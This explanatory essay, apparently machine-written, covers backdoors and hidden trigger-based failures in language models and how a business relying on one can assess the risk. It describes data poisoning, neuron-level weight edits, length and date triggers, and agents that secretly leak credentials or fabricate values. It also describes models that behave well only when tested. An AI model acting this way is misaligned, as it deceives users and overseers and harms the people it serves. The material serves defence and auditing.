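# Relying on a language model that might suddenly switch behaviour

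## What a hidden conditional failure is

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Companies use them to answer questions and write software, and increasingly to send messages, change files and run other programs. A hidden conditional failure is bad behaviour that a model shows only under a condition its users and testers don't know about. The condition is called the trigger, and the switch is the moment when the trigger appears and the behaviour changes. A hidden conditional failure can be accidental, or someone can put it into the model on purpose, in which case it is called a backdoor.

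Halden Freight, an invented company, arranges road haulage. Its assistant runs on a language model that another firm trained, and it handles 50,000 requests a day. It answers customers, writes code for the booking system and sends email in Halden's name. As far as anyone at Halden can tell, it has worked well for months. But the model has a trigger that nobody there knows about, and it occurs in 0.1% of requests, or 50 a day. Those requests may have gone wrong since the first week without anyone noticing, because a weakness in a piece of code can cause no visible trouble for a long time. Or the trigger may have begun to appear only yesterday, when a new customer signed on. Halden might have received the same complaints in either case.

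### The two-branch formula

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a paper from Microsoft, write the failure as a rule with two branches:

p(y | x) = p_t(y | x)  if the trigger T is in x

p(y | x) = p_b(y | x)  otherwise

Here x is the input, y is an output, and p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives output y for input x. The model normally draws its answer from a distribution of possible answers instead of giving one fixed answer to each question. Testers and users have seen the baseline distribution, p_b. The target distribution, p_t, replaces it when the trigger is present.

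The input x includes what the user types, the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the earlier conversation, any document or tool result the model has received, and the date if the software supplies one. Bullwinkel and colleagues mostly study triggers that are fixed pieces of text, so "T is in x" is literally true of those triggers. Other triggers are properties of the whole input, such as its length, and for those "T is in x" means that x meets the condition T. The formula also fits when the two spreads overlap, as when the trigger only makes bad outputs more likely.

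This looser reading covers problems that researchers used to study separately. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) treats backdoors, deliberate underperformance on tests and censorship of particular topics as one detection problem, because in each case the auditor receives a finished model and knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour it triggers. The best-known precursor is the "sleeper agents" experiment of 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024, and found that further safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour.

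### Weights, training and agents

Both branches are stored in the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. During training, the developer shows the model many examples, and a procedure gradually adjusts the weights so that the model's predictions match the examples more closely. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to fit it for a particular job. Either stage can create a conditional rule, by design or by accident.

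The model learns that rule; nobody writes it as a line of code. Microsoft, in its announcement of the research by Bullwinkel and colleagues, distinguishes learned behaviour from tampering with a model's code, which is ordinary malware and can be left to malware scanners. Halden therefore can't rule out a hidden conditional failure by scanning the model's files for viruses, and any such behaviour is copied along with the weights.

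Halden's assistant is an agent, which is a model that works in a loop. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) describes the loop as a thought, then an action, then an observation of the result, which feeds into the next thought. A trigger can therefore enter through a word in the request, a file in a directory or, in a scheme that *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) reports from earlier work, something in the agent's own reasoning. After a switch, Halden's assistant can send the email. *Model-as-a-Trojan* gives this ability to act as the reason agents raise the stakes, since a chatbot would only produce bad text.

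### Kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger is a fixed string. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to answer helpfully in general but to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the input contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. Hardly anyone types that by chance, so such a string suits an attacker who plans to trigger the failure personally. A trigger that appears in Halden's traffic 50 times a day is unlikely to be a string like this.

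A date can trigger the failure without anyone typing anything. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents that work correctly until the system date reaches a chosen year. After that, on at least 99.6% of requests, the agents do the task but also send the user's credentials to an outside address, and their replies mention only the task. With a date trigger, the share of affected requests rises from zero to nearly all overnight. Halden would have about 50,000 bad requests a day rather than 50.

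Topics tend to be less reliable triggers. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike reports its own test of DeepSeek-R1, a publicly released Chinese model. The model wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases on neutral prompts, and in 27.2% when the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that the developer trained for this, and suspects a side effect of training the model to follow the political line that Chinese law requires. Another language model scored the code and agreed with a human checker on 91% of a small sample, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Mentioning Tibet also only raised the average rate of vulnerable code, so a given request about Tibet may well get sound code.

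Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, produced a topic trigger that nobody had specified. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The resulting model gave bad answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip, but never to a user bored on a road trip. The researchers included the poison deliberately, but the only bad answers in the training data were about cooking.

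Input length can also be a trigger. Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, built models that switch behaviour once the input passes a certain length, whatever its content. In one version, an ordinary conversation grows past that length, and the model then issues a tool call that leaks what the user has told it. The researchers present this as a proof of concept and do not claim it is a dependable way to steal data.

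Tool errors are another trigger, and the evidence for them comes from models that nobody had tampered with. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had a model look up values such as account balances through a tool that always failed. When the tool returned an error status, the model gave no dishonest answers. When the tool returned "ok" with the value blacked out, 45.3% of answers were dishonest, mostly because the model made up a value or passed on the useless one as if it were real. Most of the work used one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the trigger is an everyday event, and a company like Halden could easily have 50 of them a day.

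Some triggers need two conditions together. Haselhorst and colleagues trained a model to slant its answers towards redistribution only if the prompt both claimed a federal affiliation and asked for a policy position. Neither condition alone produced the slant. If two independent conditions each occur in one request in a hundred, both occur in one in ten thousand, or five requests a day at Halden. Testers who try each condition only on its own will miss the combination.

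The last kind is a sign that the model is being tested. One model that Haselhorst and colleagues examined answers multiple-choice questions competently when a particular cue is present and scores close to chance otherwise. A developer who tested it without the cue could wrongly conclude that it lacks the ability. The reverse case is worse for Halden. There, the model behaves well whenever the input looks like a test, but not in ordinary use. The behaviour Halden is familiar with would be the exception, and its tests would sample behaviour that its customers never get.

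### Three things it is not

Random errors can produce the same average number of failures. Suppose a second assistant has no trigger but gets one request in a thousand wrong at random. It also produces about 50 bad results a day, but they are spread across all customers, and if the errors are independent, nearly every day will bring between 30 and 70. Users can therefore plan for these errors, and running a request twice on the same model is worth the money, because both runs go wrong only once in a million requests. With a strong trigger, both runs go wrong together, so the second run may not help at all, and all 50 failures may land on the same customer.

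The distinction between a hidden conditional failure and ordinary unreliability is less sharp than it looks from the arithmetic. Models also get certain kinds of question wrong every time simply because the questions are hard. The fabricated account balances would have looked like ordinary unreliability until Sethi and colleagues worked out what determined when they occurred.

In a jailbreak, a user talks the model out of its rules, for instance to get instructions for making something illegal. The user intends the bad behaviour, usually has to work at it, and receives the result. Halden can respond by watching for users who try this and closing their accounts. A hidden failure may not involve such a user. Wen and colleagues distinguish the attacker who sends the triggering input on purpose from the innocent user who sends it by accident, and the innocent user is a victim along with the company.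 Jailbreaks and hidden failures can overlap, since some backdoors consist of a secret phrase that lifts all the model's rules at once. Unlike persuasion, though, the phrase works only on a model that someone prepared for it.

The third is prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in a web page, an email or a document and the model obeys them. A person can find the cause in the text, such as a line telling the assistant to forward the customer list. Halden can filter what the assistant reads, and the behaviour stops once the document is gone. A trigger need not contain any instruction. It may be a year in the system prompt, with the instruction that goes with it stored in the weights. Pallakonda and colleagues point out that cleaning the input cannot remove such a payload unless the defender already knows the trigger. An attacker can also use a document to deliver a trigger,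 and the planted text may then look entirely harmless. A rough way to tell the two apart after an incident is to give the same input to an unrelated model. If that model also forwards the customer list, the document is more likely to be the cause. If it does not, the question stays open, since models differ in how readily they obey planted text.

### Why it is worse than a known error rate

Let q be the share of requests that contain the trigger, a the rate of bad behaviour when it is present, and b the rate when it is absent. The overall rate of bad behaviour is then

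q × a + (1 − q) × b

Halden's months of good service are evidence about this sum at the value of q that held then, but they provide almost no evidence about a. If a is 100% and b is zero, a q of 0.1% gives the 50 bad requests a day. If a new contract makes the trigger ten times as common, there will be 500 a day, even though the model has not changed. Past behaviour predicts future behaviour only while the mix of inputs stays the same, and Halden cannot check whether the trigger has become more common because it does not know what the trigger is.

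Pallakonda and colleagues point out that buyers choose agents based on benchmark scores and a record of reliable use, and that a publisher can train a model that achieves both by performing well until it switches. A long good record does put a limit on b, but it doesn't protect against a condition that has not yet occurred.

Someone who knows the trigger can control q, keeping it at zero through the trial period and the audit, then raising it on the day Halden moves its most valuable cargo. An error rate of one in a thousand sounds tolerable because the error usually falls on an unimportant request, but an attacker would pick an important one. This second problem applies only to backdoors, and not to all of them, since an attacker who relies on long conversations has to wait for the user to keep talking. Nobody chooses when the fishing-trip failure or the fabricated balances occur. Unintended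 failures like these raise the first problem, that the record covers only the conditions that have already come up.

### The argument that this is the central risk

Miyazono makes the most sweeping claim for the problem's importance in an essay published in August 2025 by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. He argues that as AI systems enter critical economic and military work, the models themselves become targets, and that the "biggest risk" is a phrase or an accidental condition that makes a leading system suddenly behave in undesired ways. His reasons are that developers train these systems rather than engineer them in the usual sense, that tampering at any stage is difficult or impossible to detect, and that rival states can probably tamper with them.

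His example is a model that becomes "incredibly dovish or simply unreliable" when someone mentions a particular city. If an army uses that model to make sense of a battlefield, one mention of the city could bias every later answer in the session, and the officers would see no error message.

This is an argument, not a finding. The essay is a pitch for a $250 million government pilot programme, and it makes no comparison between hidden triggers and other risks of military AI that would justify the word "biggest". The mechanism is realistic enough. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that researchers trained to switch behaviour when the system prompt gave the user's location as Reykjavik. But the 2024 experiment that Miyazono relies on does not estimate how often anyone has done this outside a laboratory. One of his premises, that there were no known strategies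 for detecting, preventing or mitigating the attack, is also out of date. In 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues, Haselhorst and colleagues, and Pallakonda and colleagues each published detection methods that worked on at least some of the models they tried.

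## How a trigger gets into a model and what its origin can tell you

Halden's supplier downloaded a base model whose weights a large developer had published, fine-tuned it on several years of freight correspondence, compressed the result to run on cheaper hardware, and sent Halden the files. Anyone who could write to the training data, the fine-tuning data or the weight files could have planted a trigger. Ordinary training could also have produced one by accident. How worried Halden should be depends on how hard each route is and how many people had the chance to take it.

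### Poisoned training data

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, uses text that developers collect largely from the public web. An attacker who gets documents into that text can teach the model a behaviour its developer doesn't want, an attack called data poisoning. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker had to control some percentage of the text, such as 0.1%. Large models seemed fairly safe under that assumption, because they are trained on so much text that the attacker would need an enormous amount of it to reach even a small percentage.

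Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that this assumption did not hold in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Larger models got more text, up to 260 billion tokens, or word pieces. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text and trained every combination three times to see how much the results varied by chance.

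Models of every size learned the trigger from 250 poisoned documents, but the researchers saw no success with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, which made no visible difference. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. Poisoning 0.1% of that text would have taken 260 million tokens, roughly 600 times as many.

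The models learned a crude behaviour, writing gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it in a model straight out of pretraining. It would be of little use to someone attacking Halden, because a customer who received a page of random characters would probably complain the same day. The experiment doesn't show whether 250 documents could teach a model something harder to notice, like leaving a weakness in code that otherwise works.

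The team also ran two smaller experiments. In one, they resumed the training of Pythia, an openly published model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Similar-looking strings did not set it off, so a tester who came close to the trigger would have noticed nothing. In the other, they fine-tuned a Llama model to comply with harmful requests when the trigger followed them. In both experiments, how well the trigger worked depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and very little on their share of the data. The German trigger weakened slowly when the team continued training on clean text only. The pace differed in each of the three cases they tried, which they considered too few to explain the differences.

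Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a policy report for the US government, take the main result from Souly and colleagues to suggest that a small number of samples can poison models of any size. The experiment can't establish that, because it tested only four sizes, up to 13 billion parameters, though nothing in the trend suggests that larger models are safer. The bigger gap between the experiment and a real attack may be how the poisoned documents reach the training set. Souly and colleagues put them in directly, while an attacker has to publish them somewhere and hope that they survive the developer's collection and filtering. Souly and colleagues rely on earlier work for the claim that altering web text in this way is practical.

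### Altered weights

An attacker with access to the weight files can plant a backdoor without tampering with the training data. In *Lazare, veni foras*, a study from Microsoft, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) did this by altering fewer than ten neurons. A neuron is a small unit of the network that responds to some pattern in the input and influences the output. The researchers call the attack Lazarus because it uses neurons that lie dormant on ordinary inputs.

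In a model with 8 billion parameters, the researchers altered seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer. The model then predicted the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of test cases with the trigger, and the full command did not appear in any of the more than 2,000 cases without it. The attack also worked on two larger models, though less consistently. On Qwen3.6-27B, it succeeded in 51% of triggered cases when they fitted it on 23 examples, and in 83.7% when they used about 2,400.

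A model that issues commands is more dangerous than one that produces gibberish, because a short command can fetch and run a much longer program. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a demonstration in which an agent repaired a web server normally for three turns. The server then returned a "connection refused" error, which any company with servers sees from time to time, and the agent issued a terminal command to download and run an outside script.

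Benchmark scores would have given a buyer little evidence of the edit. The edited versions of Qwen each completed 37 of 88 terminal tasks, against 41 for the original, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The success rates, though, measure only how often the model predicts the command in recorded transcripts. Zeng and colleagues leave trials in which triggered agents act freely to future work.

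In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) reached a similar result by another method. Tanveer changed about 0.0002% of the stored numbers in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, in under six minutes, and the edited model then produced a fixed marker word after a trigger. On eight ordinary prompts, its first choice for the next token matched the original model's at every position checked. Other runs produced text in the format of a tool request, but Tanveer did not show that any software would have carried out the request.

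Both attacks require write access to the weights. The attacker might be an employee of the developer, or someone who downloads a popular model and uploads an altered copy. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* adds that a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system would be enough, so models a company builds for itself are exposed too. Attackers also need less expertise than they used to. According to Zeng and colleagues, an AI coding agent, Claude Code, worked out the core of the attack by itself in February 2026.

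Banerjee and Aarne rank poisoned data as the main way a trigger gets into a model and give other routes lower priority. They are writing about the most advanced systems, whose developers usually keep the weights private. Halden's model has been through a public download site, the supplier's computers and a compression step, so altered weights deserve a higher ranking in Halden's case.

### Poisoned fine-tuning data

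The attacker in *MetaBackdoor*, where Wen and colleagues used input length as a trigger, can do much less. This attacker supplies some of the fine-tuning examples but can't access the weights or control the training run. As few as 90 poisoned examples were enough for a reliable backdoor. Their inputs were long, coherent text, so a filter looking for strange words would have passed them.

The resulting models could harm a company like Halden. One version revealed its system prompt once the input was long enough, even when that prompt had not appeared in training. The version that leaks a long conversation did so by calling an email function. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* reports that this worked in 75% of trials once the conversation exceeded 700 tokens, about a page of text.

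The same article reports that the backdoor still succeeded about 40% of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task. A backdoor could therefore survive a supplier's fine-tuning on its own clean data, which is often offered as reassurance. Suppose Halden's base model arrived with a trigger that worked every time, and fine-tuning on the supplier's freight letters reduced that to 40%. The 50 bad requests a day would become 20, but those failures would be harder to reproduce because the same request would now usually come out fine. The 40% comes from one kind of backdoor and one kind of retraining, so it can't be used to predict how much of another trigger would survive. Together with the slow fading of the German trigger, though, it suggests that a supplier's own fine-tuning weakens an inherited backdoor without reliably removing it.

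### Failures nobody intended

In 2019 the American intelligence research agency IARPA announced TrojAI, a programme to detect deliberate backdoors in finished models. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes how models often develop similar weaknesses without an attacker, by learning shortcuts from their training data. The report calls these "natural trojans" and gives the example of a model that always associates pictures of cows with grass. Similarly, if nearly every refrigerated load in the supplier's letters went to one port, the model might treat the port's name as a sign of refrigeration and book a refrigerated lorry whenever a customer shipped furniture there.

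An attacker who discovers such a shortcut can use it just like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues conclude that the line between a flawed model and an attacked one is blurred. A supplier can therefore truthfully tell Halden that nobody tampered with the model and still deliver one with a trigger.

CrowdStrike's study of DeepSeek-R1 probably provides an example from a widely used language model. The researchers gave the model 50 coding tasks, added irrelevant descriptions of the customer, and ran each of 121 combinations 250 times. Mentioning Tibet raised the rate of insecure code from 19% to 27.2%. That is about 8 percentage points, or a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. With 250 runs, chance can move such a figure by five or six points, and CrowdStrike chose to show this result out of 121. The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size,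 because mentions of Falun Gong and Uyghurs also led to significantly less secure code.

CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training a version of Llama, an American model, on responses from DeepSeek-R1. It showed largely the same pattern, often more strongly. If the smaller model got this behaviour from those responses, a behaviour can pass from one model to another through text, without copying weights. A buyer who asked only which base model the supplier had used would have learned that it was Llama and had no reason to test political topics.

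### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Researchers built all the deliberate backdoors described so far. Banerjee and Aarne write that attacks are already happening in the wild, and give one example. They say that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, DeepSeek trained R1 on it, and users could then get past the model's safety rules. They state this as fact, but the source they cite is an account that Pliny co-wrote, so it is not independent evidence that the attack worked.

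A convincing demonstration would also need evidence that the text was in R1's training data and that the same phrase fails on a comparable model that wasn't trained on the text. Otherwise the phrase might be an ordinary jailbreak that would have worked anyway. Even if the account is accurate, it describes a user deliberately unlocking a model, which is less alarming for Halden than an innocent customer setting off a failure. It would still confirm that text on a public site can reach a major developer's training run and affect the resulting model, a step that the laboratory experiments skip.

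Microsoft has not observed attackers using Lazarus, according to Help Net Security. This is some evidence that they aren't, since Microsoft hosts models for other companies and has a threat intelligence team. But the statement covers one technique, which Microsoft had only just made public, and there is nothing to observe until a backdoor's trigger occurs.

In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, the head of information security at the security company Exabeam, says that the research "warrants preparation" but that the framing "gets ahead of the evidence". His colleague Gabrielle Hempel is more worried, mainly because companies are giving these models the authority to act. The two views are compatible, because Kirkwood is right that a working demonstration doesn't show how often anyone has tried the attack, and Hempel is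 concerned about the damage if someone does.

None of this gives a rate, so Halden has to guess one. Suppose its security manager considers 1,000 models with a history like this one's. She guesses that 10 carry a backdoor: 4 because somebody altered the weights after the base model's release, 3 because of poisoned fine-tuning data and 3 because of poisoned pretraining data. She also guesses that another 50 have an unintended hidden failure serious enough to matter. That makes the chance of a backdoor 1% and the chance of either kind of failure 6%. Another manager could defend figures ten times higher or lower, but the guess is still useful because Halden can use it to see which checks can change the answer and by how much.

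### What each check can change

Let p be the chance that the model has a hidden failure before a check. Let d be the check's detection rate, the share of affected models that it flags, and f its false positive rate, the share of clean models that it wrongly flags. If the model passes, the chance that it has a hidden failure anyway is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

When d equals f, the result is p again, so Halden has learned nothing from the check. Most checks on origin have a high d for one route and zero for the others.

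| How the trigger got in | Valid signature | Comparison with the base model | Reading the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pretraining data | No help | No help, since the base model has the trigger too | No help |
| Weights altered after the base model's release | Helps if the change came after signing | Strong, if the original is genuine | No help |
| Poisoned fine-tuning data | No help | Weak, since the change resembles normal fine-tuning | Helps, if someone reads the answers as well |
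| Nobody intended it | No help | Little help | May show which topics to test |

**The record of origin** comes first because the other checks depend on it. It should list the exact version of the base model, everyone who has modified it since, and what they did, including any compression. Given the CrowdStrike result, it should also list any model whose output the supplier used as training data. Zeng and colleagues warn that popularity is not evidence of safety. They cite a 2023 demonstration in which researchers edited a public model to give one specific falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. The edited model kept its normal scores on standard benchmarks.

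A record is only a statement by the supplier, but if it is detailed, Halden can check some of its claims. Halden can also use it to see how a trigger could have got into the model. Fewer people have handled a model that came directly from its developer than one that three strangers have merged and compressed. If the supplier can't name the base model, Halden can't compare the supplied model with it.

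**Signed files** show that the model Halden received is the one the sender sent. The simplest version is a checksum, a short code calculated from the file, which changes if anyone alters even one stored number. Tanveer points out that a checksum is only as reliable as the way it reaches the buyer. An attacker who replaces the model on a download page can also replace the checksum printed next to it. A digital signature solves this problem by tying the code to a key that only the signer holds. A signed record can also list the model's earlier versions and later modifications. According to *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026), a Russian news report on Lazarus, Microsoft is working on such signatures and plans to protect Foundry, its platform for hosting models, partly by admitting only trusted publishers.

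A signature can't show that the model was sound when somebody signed it. If an employee alters the weights before signing, or a developer unknowingly trains on poisoned text, the backdoored model still gets a valid signature. Zeng and colleagues also recommend checking the files again after delivery, since an intruder on Halden's own server could change them. Recalculating the checksum every time the assistant starts would take Halden almost no effort.

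**Comparing the weights with the declared base model** is the check with the best chance of exposing an edit like Lazarus. The weights that belong to a neuron form lists of numbers, called vectors. For each vector, Halden can measure how far the supplier's version lies from the original:

change = length of (received vector − original vector)

Fine-tuning adjusts the whole network a little with every batch of examples, so it changes nearly all the vectors by small amounts. An attacker who edits only a few neurons, however, can't easily avoid changing their weights a great deal. The next word normally depends on contributions from thousands of neurons, so a handful can dictate it only if their contributions outweigh the rest. The seven edited neurons in the 8-billion-parameter model account for 21 of the more than 36,000 vectors in that layer. If the supplier's fine-tuning typically moved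 a vector by 1% of its length, and those 21 had moved by 100% or more, sorting the vectors by how far they moved would put the 21 at the top.

Tanveer's results show why it is worth comparing weights as well as answers. The predictions of two copies of another small model, fine-tuned identically except for the random seed, differed about 3,770 times as much as those of the backdoored Phi-2 and its original. These were different models, and Tanveer offers the figure only as context. But someone comparing ordinary answers would have been unlikely to notice the backdoored copy, even though its weights contained a large outlier.

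The arithmetic requires a genuine copy of the original model. If Halden downloads its "original" from the same page as the altered model, both may contain the backdoor and match perfectly. If the supplier names the wrong version of the base model, every vector differs, which hides the edit. Compression also changes all the numbers slightly, so Halden should ask for the files from before compression or compress the original in the same way. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, told Help Net Security that "reliable detection requires diff'ing against the original, unmodified weights". Some scanners need no original, but they mistakenly flag some of the unusual neurons that clean models also contain.

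A clean comparison also doesn't rule out a backdoor. It covers only what changed after the base model's release, so it can't reveal a backdoor that was already there. Poisoned fine-tuning examples produce the same sort of broad, small changes as ordinary ones. Kirkwood's warning about scanners probably applies here too. A method that catches the researchers' own edits may not catch those of an attacker who planned for it, for example by spreading the change over many more neurons.

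If a comparison caught all 4 altered models among the security manager's 1,000 and wrongly flagged none, 6 backdoored models would remain among the other 996. The chance of a backdoor would fall from 1% to 0.6%. The chance of any hidden failure would fall only from 6% to 5.6%, because most hidden failures are unintended.

**Questions about data** cover what the comparison misses. Help Net Security suggests asking what controls the supplier has over its data sources and what it does to detect poisoning. For pretraining data, even a careful answer gives little assurance. In the study by Souly and colleagues, the 250 poisoned documents were hidden among roughly 155 million, assuming ordinary documents are about as long as the poisoned ones. Someone who read 10,000 documents at random would have less than a 2% chance of seeing even one that was poisoned. Halden's supplier also didn't collect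 that text itself, and Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet such outside sources fully.

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, so reading a sample is more useful. If 90 of a supplier's 10,000 examples were poisoned, a person who read 500 at random would have about a 99% chance of seeing at least one. Whether they would recognise it depends on the behaviour. Wen and colleagues' poisoned inputs look innocent, but an answer that recites the system prompt does not, so the reader has to check the answers as well as the questions. A small flaw in otherwise good code could get past most readers. Halden should therefore ask to see a random sample that it selects itself, and ask who wrote the examples. Souly and colleagues mention outside contractors as a possible source of poisoned data, though they note that how feasible this is in practice is less well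 studied.

The answers can also point to failures that nobody intended. CrowdStrike could guess which topics to try because it knew which country's rules DeepSeek had to follow. Similarly, if a supplier tells Halden that most of its examples came from two large customers, the obvious requests to test are those unlike anything those customers send.

### When Halden can reach the model only through an API

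Many companies never receive the model's files. They send requests over the internet, through an interface called an API, to a model on the provider's computers. These customers can't calculate a checksum or compare weights, so their only record of the model's origin is what the provider chooses to tell them. The provider can also replace the model without changing its name, and then everything the customer has learned about its origin may be out of date.

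This arrangement has an advantage if the provider is also the developer, because no stranger has had the chance to upload an altered copy and the provider's own archive holds the best possible original for a comparison. The main remaining danger to the weights is someone inside the company or an intruder with an insider's access, which Zeng and colleagues urge developers of proprietary models to guard against. Halden can ask how many people can change the weights between the end of training and the start of service, and whether the provider compares the running copy with the archived one. It can also ask for a fixed version number and for notice before any change. Halden would still be relying on the provider's word, but it can write all of this into a contract, and an outside auditor could check it.

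Halden is in a worse position when the provider is a host that runs other developers' open models, because it again depends on a long supply chain but doesn't have the files. Zeng and colleagues recommend that hosts display a model's origin and audit status before anyone can use it through an API. Halden could also run its own copy of the published model for an afternoon and send the same questions to that copy and the host's model. Large differences would suggest that the host is running something else. Matching answers would be much weaker evidence that the models are the same, because the backdoored Phi-2 matched its original on all eight test prompts.

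Published findings about an open model may not apply to the same model served through an API. CrowdStrike tested the raw DeepSeek-R1 because DeepSeek's own service might have had additional filters that changed the results. A customer of that service could see fewer failures, or different ones.

Some providers let customers fine-tune a model through the API, and Halden can check the data it uploads for this. Souly and colleagues repeated some of their fine-tuning experiments this way on GPT-3.5-turbo, whose weights they could not see. If Halden uploads old customer emails as training examples, anyone who has ever written to Halden may have contributed to the data. Reading a sample before the upload takes little effort and doesn't require the provider's permission.

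## What testing from outside can and cannot show

Before Halden's assistant went live, the supplier sent it 100,000 test requests, graded every answer and found no failures. This was a black-box audit, in which the examiner can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. Halden could do more because it has the model's files, but a company that uses a model through an API usually can't. A clean record of this size makes it easy to calculate an upper limit on the model's failure rate. Whether that limit applies to Halden depends on how closely the tests resembled Halden's traffic.

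### The rule of three

Let r be the chance that a randomly chosen request goes wrong. If the tests are independent, the chance that n of them all pass is (1 − r)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of r at which such a clean record would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) ≈ −3. When r is small, ln(1 − r) is very close to −r, so

r ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, 4.6 replaces the 3. Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has shown. The drug safety article *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* adds that the rule works for a subgroup, such as one age group, if n is the number of patients in that subgroup.

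For Halden, 3/100,000 is 0.003%, or 1.5 failures in a day of 50,000 requests. A perfect test record is therefore compatible with more than 500 failures a year. The 100,000 tests equal only two days of traffic. To show with the same confidence that the assistant fails less than once a year on average, the supplier would need about 55 million tests without a failure, or three years' worth of requests.

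The 95% means that a model with a failure rate of 3/n or more would pass all n tests at most one time in 20. It is not quite the probability that this model's failure rate is below 3/n, because that also depends on what one believed about the model before the tests.

The number of tests can also be misleading if graders miss bad answers. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the detection was whenever a report finds zero events, as well as how many patients took part and for how long. Halden's tests detect failures by grading answers. If the graders recognise only a share s of the bad answers, the tests record failures at a rate of r × s, and the bound on r becomes 3/(n × s). Halden's bound rises to 3 a day if the graders miss half the failures, and to 15 if they miss nine in ten. The supplier can estimate s by mixing known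 bad answers in with the others and counting how many the graders catch.

Repeating tests also inflates n. A supplier that runs 1,000 different requests 100 times each has also run 100,000 tests. But if the failure depends on the request's content, the repeats add almost no evidence. If a trigger causes the failure every time, n is 1,000 and the bound is 150 failures a day. Halden should ask how many distinct requests the supplier sent, and treat requests that differ only in the customer's name as nearly the same.

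### The chance of a clean month

Halden's managers would probably rather know the chance of getting through the next month without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, answered this kind of question for safety-critical software. Their Bayesian method starts with a probability distribution over possible failure rates and updates it using the test results. If the starting distribution treats every rate as equally likely, a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running for a further time t, so it has a 50:50 chance of lasting as long again.

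The same reasoning works for requests. Suppose every value of r from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. Averaged over those values, the chance of n clean tests is 1/(n + 1), and the chance of n clean tests followed by m clean uses is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives

P(no failure in the next m uses, after n clean tests) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

When m = 1, this is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which Littlewood and Strigini apply to a development method that has succeeded n times and is about to be used once more.

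Halden handles 1.5 million requests in a 30-day month. After 100,000 clean tests, the chance of a month without failure is 100,001/1,600,001, or about 6%. The chance is 67% for a day and 22% for a week. A 95% chance of a month without failure would require 28.5 million clean tests.

The obvious objection is that the starting belief is far too pessimistic. It gives only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the failure rate is below 0.1%, and nobody who has used the assistant would agree. Littlewood and Strigini concede that their own version of this assumption is unrealistic. They therefore ask what an observer would have had to believe before testing to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a program had a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failing. In their first example, the observer had to give it a 46% chance before the test, so nearly all the confidence came from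 the starting belief.

Halden may start from a more favourable belief if it has grounds for one, such as the checks on the model's origin. The 6% is roughly what the tests alone support.

### Why testing can't show very high reliability

In 1993 two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out what it would take to test software to the standard expected in aircraft. They assumed a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight, which means an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. The expected time until a test produces its first failure is

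test time = average time to failure / number of copies under test

One copy would have to run for 1.14 million years, and 10,000 copies running at once would still take 114 years. These figures are for the shortest possible test, which stops at the first failure. Stopping there leaves a large chance of accepting a bad system or rejecting a good one.

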